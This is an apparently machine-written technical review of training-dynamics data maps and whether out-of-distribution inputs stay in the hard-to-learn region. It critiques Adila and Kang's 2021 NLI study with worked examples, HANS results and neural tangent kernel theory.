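# Training-dynamics maps and out-of-distribution detection: do unfamiliar inputs stay hard to learn?

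## Data maps, unfamiliar inputs and what "hard to learn" can mean

A data map plots each example in a labelled dataset according to how a model's predictions for it behave during training. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. This matters because a classifier assigns one of its labels to any input. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier that names a dish when someone uploads a selfie.

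Adila and Kang (2021), in *Understanding Out-of-distribution*, connected data maps to out-of-distribution detection by proposing that unfamiliar examples stay in the region of the map where the model keeps failing, while familiar examples leave it as training goes on. If they are right, the record of a training run contains a signal of distribution shift. Whether they can be right depends a good deal on what "hard to learn" means for an input that was not in the training data.

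### From a training run to a map

A classifier takes an input and outputs a probability for each label in a fixed list. Training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each meant to raise the probability of the right labels for a small batch of examples. One full pass through the training set is an epoch. An example's trajectory is the sequence of probabilities that the model assigns to the example's true label, recorded at the end of each epoch. "Training dynamics" is the general term for how a model's outputs on an example change during training.

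Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, reduced each trajectory to a point on a plane. Write $p_e(y^*\mid x)$ for the probability of the true label $y^*$ of input $x$ at the end of epoch $e$, and $E$ for the number of epochs. Confidence is the mean of the trajectory:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y^*\mid x)$$

Variability is its standard deviation:

$$\hat{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\bigl(p_e(y^*\mid x)-\hat{\mu}\bigr)^2}$$

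A coarser measure, correctness, is the fraction of epochs at which the true label has the highest probability of all the labels:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\mathbb{1}\bigl[y^* = \arg\max_{y}\, p_e(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

The map shows variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis, with points coloured by correctness. "Confidence" is an awkward technical term here, because it refers only to the probability the model gives the true label. A model that gives a wrong label a probability of .97 is confident in the everyday sense, but the example's confidence on the map is close to zero.

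Here are four invented examples from a task with three labels and five epochs of training.

| Example | Probability of the true label, epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | .60, .85, .95, .97, .98 | .87 | .14 | 1 |
| Sinking | .10, .08, .05, .04, .03 | .06 | .03 | 0 |
| Swinging | .20, .80, .30, .90, .40 | .52 | .28 | .4 or .6 |
| Flat | .33, .33, .33, .33, .33 | .33 | 0 | undecided |

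For the climbing example, the five probabilities add up to 4.35, so the mean is .87. The squared distances from that mean add up to .1018, and dividing by five and taking the square root gives .14. The swinging example's correctness depends on its last epoch, where the true label has a probability of .40 and the other two labels share the remaining .60. If they split it evenly, the model predicts the true label, but if one of them has more than .40, the model predicts that label instead.

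The climbing example is in the easy-to-learn region (high confidence, low variability), the sinking one is in the hard-to-learn region (low confidence, low variability), and the swinging one is in the ambiguous region (high variability). The regions have no fixed borders. To select a subset from one of them, Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked the examples and took the top third.

An example can have low confidence and low variability either because the model consistently favors wrong labels or because it favors no label at all. The sinking example is the first kind. By the end of training, the other labels together hold .97 of the probability. The flat example is the second kind. Its probability stays evenly split among the labels, as though the model had received no input, so its height on the map depends only on the number of labels. It would sit at .50 with two labels and at .10 with ten,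 where it would be hard to tell from the sinking example.

The real maps come from RoBERTa-large, a language model that Swayamdipta and colleagues trained for five or six epochs on each of four English datasets. Two of these, SNLI and MultiNLI, test natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. WinoGrande is a fill-in-the-blank test of common sense, and QNLI tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question. In every dataset most examples were easy to learn, and the points formed a bell-shaped curve. That shape is partly due to arithmetic. A set of probabilities with mean $\mu$ cannot have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, so examples near the top and bottom of the map cannot vary much.

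An example's position on a data map is fairly reproducible. Across five random initialisations on WinoGrande, the average correlation was at least .75 for both confidence and variability. A different architecture tends to give a map of similar shape but can move an individual example to another region. On a sentiment dataset, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, found mostly small differences between four encoders, one of them built from a modern Llama model. They also extended the maps to tasks with more than one label per example, such as grammatical tagging and parsing, by averaging the probability of the correct answer over the parts of an example. Difficulty on a data map thus depends on the example, the model and the rest of the training data, so the same sentence could be easy in one dataset and hard in another.

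### What the hard-to-learn region already contains

Whether or not unfamiliar inputs gather in the hard-to-learn region, Swayamdipta and colleagues suspected that mislabelled examples do. One SNLI example pairs a sentence about photographers taking pictures of a girl with a sentence about a photographer taking a picture of a boy, and the second is labelled as following from the first. A model that has learned the task from half a million other pairs will keep giving that label a low probability.

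To test the suspicion, they flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, chosen from the easy-to-learn region where existing errors were least likely, and trained again. The flipped examples' confidence fell, and their variability rose somewhat. A linear classifier using only confidence separated flipped from clean examples perfectly on a balanced test set, while one using only variability reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 70%.

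Finding artificial errors planted among the easiest examples is a lenient test, so the results on the original data are more informative. The confidence-based classifier flagged about 15,000 of roughly 500,000 SNLI examples. Two of the researchers re-annotated a sample of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the existing labels. In the SNLI sample, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. In WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%.

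That is good evidence for using data maps to clean datasets, although the annotators accepted the labels of between a quarter and a third of the flagged examples. *Smart Cuts* (2025), which applies data maps to finding security flaws in code, attributes hard-to-learn examples to noise, mislabelling or inherent complexity. These other causes are a problem for out-of-distribution detection, because a detector that treated every example in the hard-to-learn region as unfamiliar would also flag ordinary examples with bad labels.

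### What counts as unfamiliar

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. This definition is of little use until someone decides which differences count. Arora, Huang and He (2021) observed in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* that there was little consensus on a formal definition of OOD, and that detection methods that did well on one kind of shift did badly on another.

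Most of the disagreement concerns new classes versus changed inputs. Under semantic shift, inputs belong to classes that were absent from the training data. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the examples of a bicycle, which is a semantic shift for a system with no bicycle category, and night-time, which is a covariate shift because the categories are familiar but the system may perform worse. In text, a request for meal vouchers is a semantic shift for a flight-booking assistant. Moving a sentiment classifier from film reviews to book reviews is close to a covariate shift, since the words of praise stay much the same while the surrounding vocabulary changes.

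Research on images mostly reserves "OOD" for new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats a blurry photograph of a dog as ID for a classifier that has a dog label, because "dog" is still the right answer. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same convention. Research on language often uses the term more loosely. Swayamdipta and colleagues called a test set OOD if it was collected independently of the training set, and Adila and Kang used differences in genre and sentence structure. Their OOD examples belonged to the same kind of task as the training data, so the model had labels that could be right for them, and many would count as ID under the image convention.

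Near-OOD inputs differ slightly from the training data, and far-OOD inputs are unrelated to it. *OpenOOD* (2022), the earlier version of the benchmark, defines near-OOD datasets as those with only new classes, and far-OOD datasets as those that also have an obvious change of style or domain. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, photographs of other objects from CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet are near OOD. Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and landscapes are far OOD. For ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to separate near from far by meaning. They instead sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, so "far" on that benchmark means "easy to detect" by construction.

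A detector gives higher scores to inputs that seem more unfamiliar. The usual measure of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank ID inputs above OOD inputs. Suppose the score is one minus confidence, and that the sinking and swinging examples in the table above are OOD while the climbing and flat ones are ID. The OOD scores are then .94 and .48, and the ID scores are .13 and .67. Three of the four OOD–ID pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

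AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed handwritten characters from other alphabets to a digit classifier. On average, the classifier gave its top label a probability of 86%, far too high for images that are not digits. The AUROC was still 0.96, because real digits usually scored higher.

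### Four ways to give a new input a trajectory

A data map requires each input's true label and its trajectory, a record of the model's outputs on that input during training. An input that arrives after training may have neither. If it belongs to a new class, even labelling it doesn't help, because the model has no probability for that label. For example, a classifier whose only labels are cat, dog and bird has no $p_e(y^*\mid x)$ for a bicycle. Familiar data can also lack a trajectory. SNLI's development set is normally kept out of training, so Swayamdipta and colleagues added it to the training set to get its training dynamics. Four methods get around these problems, but they do not all measure the same thing.

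The most literal extension of the 2020 method is to add the unfamiliar examples, with their labels, to the training set. "Hard to learn" then means that training steps on the example itself are slow to raise the probability of its label. But an input in the training set is no longer strictly outside the training distribution, so "OOD" has to mean a minority from another source. Yang and colleagues describe a related task, outlier detection, in which all the data, including the contamination, is available from the start and the majority defines what is in-distribution.

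Adila and Kang **held inputs out of training but used their known labels**. They trained on one dataset and, after each epoch, computed confidence and variability for labeled test examples. Because the model never trained on these examples, their trajectories show how far learning from other data carries over to them. Low confidence here is a failure to generalize, and "hard to learn" is a slightly misleading name for it, since the model had no chance to learn the example. The method suits diagnosis better than deployment because a live system does not have the input's true label.

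With a label in hand, a full trajectory is not strictly necessary either. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure the difficulty of a held-out example with two trained models. One, $g'$, has learned from the inputs, and the other, $g$, has learned only from blank inputs ($\varnothing$), so that all it can capture is how common each label is. The measure is the difference between their log-probabilities for the true label:

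$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

The regions of a data map have distinct ranges of average PVI, which suggests that the two approaches measure related properties. PVI also distinguishes the flat example from the sinking one, which the map groups together. With three equally common labels, the blank-input model gives each a probability of one third. Using the fifth-epoch probabilities from the table, the climbing example scores about +1.6 bits, the flat one about zero and the sinking one about −3.5. Zero means that the input did not change the label's probability, and a strongly negative value means that the input greatly lowered it. Some of the lowest-scoring examples in SNLI and in CoLA, a grammar dataset, were mislabelled.

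**Another option is to hold the input out and use the model's predicted label.** This is the label the model ranks highest, so any input can have a trajectory if someone saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters from different points in training. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector is the single-checkpoint version: it uses the top label's probability in the finished model and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. This is practical, but it changes where examples fall on the map. If one wrong label takes all the probability that the sinking example's true label lacks, the sinking example's confidence jumps from .06 to .94, and it lands among the easy ones. The flat example stays at .33, which is now the lowest possible value, because the highest of three probabilities must be at least a third. Low confidence on this map means that the probability is spread across labels,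 and confident mistakes look the same as confident correct predictions. In one such mistake that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported, a digit classifier gave random noise a top probability of 91%.

Another option is to train the network on the new input with an assigned target, which can be an arbitrary label or the input itself. In the second case, the network learns to compress and rebuild the input, and the reconstruction error replaces the label's probability as the measure of difficulty. Yang and colleagues list reconstruction as one of four main families of detection methods. Neither version needs a true label, but both need training on the new input. With an arbitrary label, unfamiliar inputs may even be easier to learn than familiar ones. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", thousands of correctly labelled dogs in the training set make that label harder to learn. An unfamiliar image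 may have no similar training examples to counter its false label, so the model could fit it sooner.

A result from one of these set-ups may not hold in another. A model might fit an unfamiliar input slowly when the input has its own label, fit it quickly when the label is arbitrary, and make a confident wrong prediction about it when it is left out of training.

### A different finding about out-of-distribution data

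*Dataset Cartography* also reports a well-known OOD result that is easily mistaken for support for Adila and Kang's hypothesis. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models on a third of each dataset, chosen by region of the data map, and compared them with models trained on everything. The model trained on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande scored 1.6 percentage points higher on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test of the same skill, but one point lower on WinoGrande itself. On a version of QNLI with distracting sentences added, training on the most ambiguous third raised the score by 2.2 points. Training on the hard-to-learn third also raised scores on these two OOD tests, by 1.2 and 1.6 points. The highest-confidence third of WinoGrande gave worse results than a random third.

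Training on only ambiguous examples failed when they made up 17% of WinoGrande or less, and the model performed at chance. Replacing a tenth of that subset with easy-to-learn examples made training succeed.

All of this concerns generalization, or how well a model answers questions that differ from its training data. The 2020 maps plot training examples from the original datasets. The experiment used OOD inputs only to test the trained model and did not place them on the maps. Adila and Kang's hypothesis is about where OOD inputs would fall on a map, and a detector built on it would aim to recognise such inputs whether or not the model answers them correctly. The claim about generalization and this hypothesis could each be true without the other, and they partly conflict. Better generalization raises the probability of the true label on shifted inputs, which moves those inputs out of the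 hard-to-learn region and shrinks the gap that a detector would rely on.

The selection result does not hold for every kind of data. Lago and colleagues repeated the exercise with training text written by language models. Subsets with high correctness tended to give better and more consistent results, especially on OOD test sets, while subsets of difficult examples generally did worse.

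## The 2021 study that proposed the hypothesis

Adila and Kang published their hypothesis in an eight-page workshop paper at NeurIPS 2021, a machine learning conference, and called the study preliminary. Because language models are far less accurate on OOD data than on ID data, they predicted that "most OOD samples will stay in the hard-to-learn regions" of the test map at every epoch, while most ID examples would eventually move to the easy-to-learn region. They hoped to explain this difference with a second hypothesis, that a model relies more on shortcuts when its input is unfamiliar.

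### The datasets and the training runs

All the study's data are for natural language inference, the task of judging whether a conclusion follows from a premise. The study uses three datasets from a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced in *GLUE*. MNLI (MultiNLI) has 393,000 training pairs, with premises from ten kinds of sources, including transcribed speech, fiction and government reports. Its three labels are entailment (the conclusion follows), contradiction and neutral. RTE has only 2,500 training pairs, based on news and Wikipedia text, and two labels, entailment and not entailment.

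WNLI has 634 training pairs and the same two labels, but it is based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trophy that didn't fit into a suitcase because "it" was too large. In WNLI, the premise is the whole sentence, and the conclusion is the part containing the pronoun, with the pronoun replaced by one of the candidates. Here, "The trophy was too large" follows from the premise, but "The suitcase was too large" does not.

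Adila and Kang combined the datasets in three ways:

| Training data | ID test data | OOD test data |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI development set | WNLI training set |
| MNLI | MNLI development set | RTE development set |
| RTE | RTE development set | WNLI training set |

Adila and Kang counted a dataset as OOD if its genre and sentence structure differed from the training data, citing WNLI's origin in fiction books as an example. The genre difference is doubtful for their main pairing, MNLI with WNLI, because MNLI also contains fiction. In addition, Wang and colleagues mention fiction books as the source of WNLI's evaluation set, but Adila and Kang used its training set. The difference in structure is much clearer. Crowdworkers wrote MNLI's conclusions as new sentences, while WNLI's conclusions nearly copy part of the premise.

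Adila and Kang trained RoBERTa for 8 epochs on MNLI and 50 on RTE, using the same random seed in every experiment. By the end of training, the training error had settled at around 0.02. After each epoch, they recomputed confidence and variability for every training and test example, and published the maps for epochs 2 and 8.

Each map covers all the epochs so far, so an example's position changes slowly. Suppose a model gives an example's true label a probability of .05 in the first four epochs and .95 in the next four. On the map for epoch 4, the example is in the hard-to-learn region. By epoch 8, the model has been right for four epochs, but the example's confidence is only .50 and its variability is .45, which puts it in the ambiguous region. An example that the model learns late will therefore look ambiguous for some time before it looks easy.

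### The word-overlap heuristic

To interpret the maps, Adila and Kang marked each example according to a shortcut that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) had described in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. The shortcut, called the lexical overlap heuristic, is the assumption that a premise entails any conclusion made up of the premise's own words. This is correct for "The banker near the judge saw the actor", which entails "The banker saw the actor", but wrong for "The doctors visited the lawyer", which does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". A pair with this kind of overlap supports the heuristic if the conclusion follows and contradicts it if the conclusion does not.

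Training on MNLI encourages this heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and only 261 that contradict it. The contradicting pairs are also weak evidence against it, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the conclusion. A model can learn a separate rule about negation for those and keep the heuristic for everything else.

McCoy and colleagues then built a test set called HANS, with equal numbers of supporting and contradicting pairs. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa. All four were almost always right on the supporting pairs but mostly scored below 10% on the contradicting pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

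Adila and Kang measured overlap as the share of the conclusion's words that also appear in the premise. With $s_1$ for the set of words in the premise and $s_2$ for the set of words in the conclusion:

$$m_2 = \frac{|s_1 \cap s_2|}{|s_2|}$$

After each epoch, Adila and Kang calculated the correlation between $m_2$ and confidence for the training, ID test and OOD test examples. If a model uses the heuristic, more overlap should raise the probability it gives to entailment. Confidence should therefore rise with overlap among entailed pairs, where entailment is the true label, and fall with overlap among the other pairs. They also calculated the correlation for each class separately, because the two effects can cancel out when all the pairs are pooled.

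### What the plots showed

The main text reports the MNLI–WNLI pairing. On the training map, pairs that contradict the heuristic either stayed in the hard-to-learn region or moved towards the ambiguous one. This would be expected from the MNLI counts, since a model that has learned the heuristic from 2,158 pairs will keep getting the exceptions wrong for a while. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) similarly reports that training examples a weak model got wrong with high certainty were in the hard-to-learn region of that model's data map. That is close to true by definition, but it is consistent with the view that hard examples are cases where an easy rule fails.

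The pattern was reversed on the test map, where the OOD pairs that stayed in the hard-to-learn region were the ones that support the heuristic. Adila and Kang conjectured that the kind of example that is hard for a model "completely flips" when the data are OOD.

They also compared how well supporting and contradicting pairs mixed on the maps. By epoch 8, the two were thoroughly mixed in the easy-to-learn region of the training map, which suggests that the model had learned something better than the heuristic. The OOD pairs in the ambiguous region of the test map were much less mixed. Adila and Kang took this to mean that the model is slower to apply its more general knowledge to OOD inputs.

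The correlations between overlap and confidence were fairly low when all labels were pooled, and the pooled OOD correlation fell over the epochs. Among entailed pairs, however, the OOD correlation kept rising and diverged widely from the training and ID correlations. Adila and Kang concluded that the model was more prone to use the heuristic on OOD inputs.

### Why the two findings are hard to reconcile

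If the model relied on word overlap for WNLI, it would answer "entailment" whenever a conclusion reused the premise's words. It would then label the supporting pairs correctly, and they would be in the easy-to-learn region. Adila and Kang found these pairs in the hard-to-learn region, so the model must have been giving entailment a low probability, rather than the high probability that relying on overlap would produce.

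The findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the probabilities. If three entailed pairs had overlaps of .8, .9 and 1 and confidences of .05, .10 and .15, the correlation would be 1, yet the model would get all three wrong. RoBERTa could have been sensitive to overlap in this way while rejecting most of the entailed pairs. But that is a much weaker claim than that the model uses overlap to decide its answers.

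WNLI is also a poor dataset for measuring this correlation. As Kocijan and colleagues point out, each WNLI conclusion is a piece of the premise with the pronoun replaced by a candidate that also comes from the premise. Almost every pair therefore has an overlap near the maximum of 1, and both conclusions about the trophy and the suitcase have an overlap of exactly 1. The correlation depends on the few pairs with lower overlap, perhaps caused by a trivial difference such as a possessive ending.

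A simpler possible explanation for the flip is that the model answered "not entailment" to nearly every WNLI pair, whatever the words. The entailed pairs, which support the heuristic, would then be hard, and the rest would be easy. Reporting how often the model gave each answer would have tested this, but Adila and Kang did not do so.

Converting the labels could add to the effect. A model trained on MNLI has three outputs, but WNLI has two labels, and Adila and Kang did not specify how they converted one to the other. If they added the probabilities for contradiction and neutral, a completely undecided model would give .67 to "not entailment" and .33 to "entailment", which would put the entailed pairs lower on the map. On HANS, McCoy and colleagues found that the conversion method made little difference to accuracy, because their models almost always gave more than half the probability to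 one label. The conversion therefore matters only if RoBERTa was often undecided about WNLI.

The flip does not seem to be a general property of OOD data. HANS also differs from MNLI in sentence structure, since McCoy and colleagues generated it from templates, but its supporting pairs were easy and its contradicting pairs were hard.

### What the plots can establish

The hypothesis is about most OOD examples, but Adila and Kang did not report how many examples fell in each region, and the finding they described concerns only the pairs that support the heuristic. Those pairs make up about half of WNLI's training set, because the set is balanced between its two labels and overlap is high under both.

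Most of WNLI is unlikely to stay in the hard-to-learn region, which Adila and Kang describe as containing the examples that the model gets wrong across epochs. Most examples can be in that region only if the model's accuracy is below 50%, and even guessing gives 50% on a balanced two-label test. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and measured an accuracy of 56% on WNLI's training and development sets combined. A model with that accuracy could get at most 44% of the examples wrong at every epoch. A weaker hypothesis, that OOD examples are more likely than ID examples to stay hard, is more plausible.

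The weaker form, though, nearly restates the accuracy gap that Adila and Kang started from. A model with low confidence in the true label is getting the answer wrong, so a dataset on which it makes more mistakes will have more examples at the bottom of the map.

The study gives no detection score, but it is possible to work out roughly what the accuracy gap alone would provide. Suppose that every example has a confidence near 1 if the model gets it right and near 0 if it gets it wrong, and use one minus confidence as the OOD score. Write $a_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and $a_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ for the two accuracies. An OOD example outranks an ID example when the model is wrong about the first and right about the second. If ties count as half, the AUROC works out as:

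$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\mathrm{ID}} - a_{\mathrm{OOD}}}{2}$$

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, report 89.3% accuracy on MNLI's development set for RoBERTa-large after six epochs. With 56.1% for WNLI, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.67, which is better than chance but unimpressive for a detector that has access to the correct labels. Trajectories would have to beat 0.67 to show that they contain information beyond the accuracy gap, and Adila and Kang did not make that comparison.

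Adila and Kang's measurements on MNLI may also have been too infrequent to show ID examples moving into the easy-to-learn region. With batches of 20, one epoch is nearly 20,000 training steps. Bandel and colleagues' RoBERTa-large reached 87.8% accuracy after its first epoch, 1.5 points below its accuracy after six. Most of the expected movement would have been over before Adila and Kang recorded their first probabilities. RTE, with about 125 steps per epoch, is better suited to the question, but, as they noted, few of its pairs support or contradict the heuristic.

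Confidence requires true labels, but variability can be estimated without them. To find ambiguous examples in unlabelled text, Liu and colleagues ran the text through saved checkpoints, calculated the standard deviation of each label's probability across them, and took the largest. This estimate correlated highly with variability calculated from true labels. But easy and hard examples both have low variability, so the estimate cannot separate the two regions that the hypothesis is about.

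### Is WNLI hard because it is unfamiliar?

Even a large gap between MNLI and WNLI would not show that unfamiliarity was the cause, because WNLI was also hard for models trained on it, for which it is ID. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, found that no system on the GLUE leaderboard had beaten the strategy of always giving the most common answer, which scores 65.1% on WNLI's unbalanced test set. Human annotators scored 95.9%. Nangia and Bowman attributed the difficulty to the small training set and to the original puzzles, which experts had designed to contain no statistical cues that a simple system could exploit.

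Models do much better on WNLI after training on other data that teaches them to resolve pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues reached 74.7% with a BERT model trained on other pronoun puzzles. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) reports 85.6% for a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande, a separate dataset that tests the same skill. Models trained on WNLI's own examples did poorly, so the missing skill explains the difficulty better than unfamiliar genre or sentence structure.

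A fairer test would use OOD data that are easy for a model to learn and ID examples of matched difficulty, since the hard-to-learn region also contains many ID examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, and all 100 models got the same 526 of the 9,815 development examples wrong. Some of the 526 arguably have incorrect labels, and others require counting or world knowledge.

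### The study's stated limits and later evidence

Adila and Kang acknowledged two main limitations. They wanted datasets chosen more carefully so that ID and OOD data would be as separate as possible. They also warned that the correlation between overlap and confidence could be spurious, with an unobserved factor affecting both. They suggested repeating the measurement on random subsets, but that would only show whether the correlation is stable, because a confounding factor in the full dataset would also be present in the subsets. Rewriting sentences to change their overlap while keeping everything else fixed would be a better test. For future work, they proposed trying other heuristics, such as ones based on negation, and running similar experiments on images.

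They used a single random seed and did not list this among the limits, though it is a serious one for OOD results. The 100 BERT models in *BERTs of a feather* differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Their accuracy on MNLI ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, but on HANS pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic it ranged from 5% to 55%. With one seed, those pairs might look almost entirely hard or about half solved. The effect is smaller in image classifiers. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates, from 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, that the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary validation set and 0.257 on a set of sketches.

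No one seems to have published a direct replication of Adila and Kang's experiment. The closest later test is the one by Bandel and colleagues, who trained models on MNLI and measured their accuracy on the overlap part of HANS after one epoch and after six. They drew no data maps, but they trained each model six times and reported the median. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Supporting pairs, 1 epoch | Supporting pairs, 6 epochs | Contradicting pairs, 1 epoch | Contradicting pairs, 6 epochs |
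|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 97.3 | 62.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 91.1 | 82.6 | 27.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4 | 98.0 | 9.7 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8 | 99.6 | 81.4 | 92.4 |

The RoBERTa results count against the hypothesis as Adila and Kang stated it. RoBERTa-base got nine in ten of the contradicting pairs wrong after one epoch but most of them right after six, without training on any HANS examples. On a data map, many of these pairs would have left the hard-to-learn region, and the supporting pairs would never have been in it. The results also conflict with the idea that models rely increasingly on overlap for OOD inputs, since all four models relied on it less after longer training.

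Only BERT-base shows a hint of the flip. Its accuracy on supporting pairs fell from 97.3% to 62.0% as its accuracy on contradicting pairs rose, so it seems to have become more likely to answer "not entailment" to any pair with high overlap. Something similar may have happened to Adila and Kang's model on WNLI.

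## Theory: why gradient descent fits some examples later than others

RoBERTa's predictions on the HANS pairs changed during training, although it never trained on them. This is possible because a network computes all its outputs from the same parameters, so a training step on one example also shifts the outputs on others. The size of those shifts determines which examples the network fits early or late, and how its outputs change on inputs it never trains on.

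### How one training step affects another example

Take a network whose output $f(x)$ is a single number, with a target of $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. Its loss on a training example $u$ with target $y_u$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(f(u)-y_u)^2$. A gradient step changes the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta = \eta\,\bigl(y_u-f(u)\bigr)\,\nabla f(u)$$

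where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla f(u)$ lists how sensitive the output on $u$ is to each parameter. For any other input $x$, a small change in the parameters changes the output by roughly $\nabla f(x)\cdot(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta)$. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta\,K(x,u)\,\bigl(y_u-f(u)\bigr), \qquad K(x,u)=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(u)$$

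The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to study training through a network's outputs instead of its parameters. $K(x,u)$ is large when the outputs on $x$ and $u$ depend on the same parameters in the same way. Suppose the output on $u$ is 0.20, its target is 1, the learning rate is 0.01, $K(u,u)$ is 1 and $K(x,u)$ is 0.9. One training step on $u$ raises the output on $u$ by 0.0080 and the output on $x$ by 0.0072, whatever the true label of $x$ is.

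Classifiers that output probabilities behave in much the same way. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) writes the change in the log-probabilities for $x$ as the product of the kernel, the gap between the predicted probabilities for $u$ and its label, and a correction that depends on the current prediction for $x$. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but had almost no effect on the prediction for an image of a 0.

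### Why errors shrink at different speeds

Training on $n$ examples at once adds up all these effects. Let $r$ be the list of errors $y_i-f(x_i)$, and let $K$ now stand for the $n\times n$ table of similarities between training examples. If the similarities stay constant, each full step changes the errors by

$$r_{k+1} = (I-\eta K)\,r_k$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Every error depends on all the others, which makes the equation hard to read as it stands. But certain patterns of error across the examples keep their shape and only shrink. These are the eigenvectors $v_i$ of $K$, which satisfy $Kv_i=\lambda_i v_i$ for some number $\lambda_i$, the eigenvalue. If $c_i$ is the amount of pattern $v_i$ in the errors, multiplying both sides of the equation by $v_i$ gives

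$$c_i(k) = (1-\eta\lambda_i)^k\,c_i(0) \approx e^{-\eta\lambda_i k}\,c_i(0)$$

The approximation holds when $\eta\lambda_i$ is small. Patterns with smaller eigenvalues therefore take longer to disappear. If $\eta\lambda_i$ is above 2, the error grows with each step, which sets an upper limit on the learning rate.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for a network with one very wide hidden layer. They wanted to explain why networks fit random labels more slowly than real ones. On pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR, the real labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. Training was slower with the random labels, and slower still with labels built to match the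 eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

How quickly gradient descent fits an example therefore depends on the input, on how many similar examples are in the training set, and on whether their labels agree with the example's own.

### A worked example

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, and each example has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.9 to other members of its cluster and 0 to everything else. In the kernel that Arora and colleagues analysed, scaled so that self-similarity is 1, two inputs of equal length have a similarity of 0.9 when they point about 13 degrees apart.

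In a cluster of $n$ examples with the same label, the errors start out equal. Each example gets a contribution of 1 from itself and 0.9 from each of the others, so the eigenvalue is $1+0.9(n-1)$. That is 90.1 for a familiar cluster of 100 and 45.1 for an OOD cluster of 50. An isolated OOD example gets only its own contribution, so its eigenvalue is 1.

A mislabelled member of a cluster needs a different output from its neighbors. When the errors over a cluster sum to zero, each member's error is the negative of the sum of the other members' errors, so the eigenvalue is $1-0.9=0.1$.

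The table assumes that all outputs start at zero and gives each error as a percentage of its starting size:

| Training example | Eigenvalue | Error at time 5 | Error at time 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the familiar cluster of 100 | 90.1 | 1% | 0% |
| Member of the OOD cluster of 50 | 45.1 | 10% | 0% |
| Isolated OOD example | 1 | 95% | 0.7% |
| Mislabelled member of the familiar cluster | 0.1 | 196% | 120% |

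For example, the OOD cluster's error at time 5 is $e^{-0.01\times 45.1\times 5}=e^{-2.255}\approx .10$. Time here is continuous, as if each step were split into many tiny ones. After five whole steps, the error would be 5% instead of 10%, but the order of the rows would be the same.

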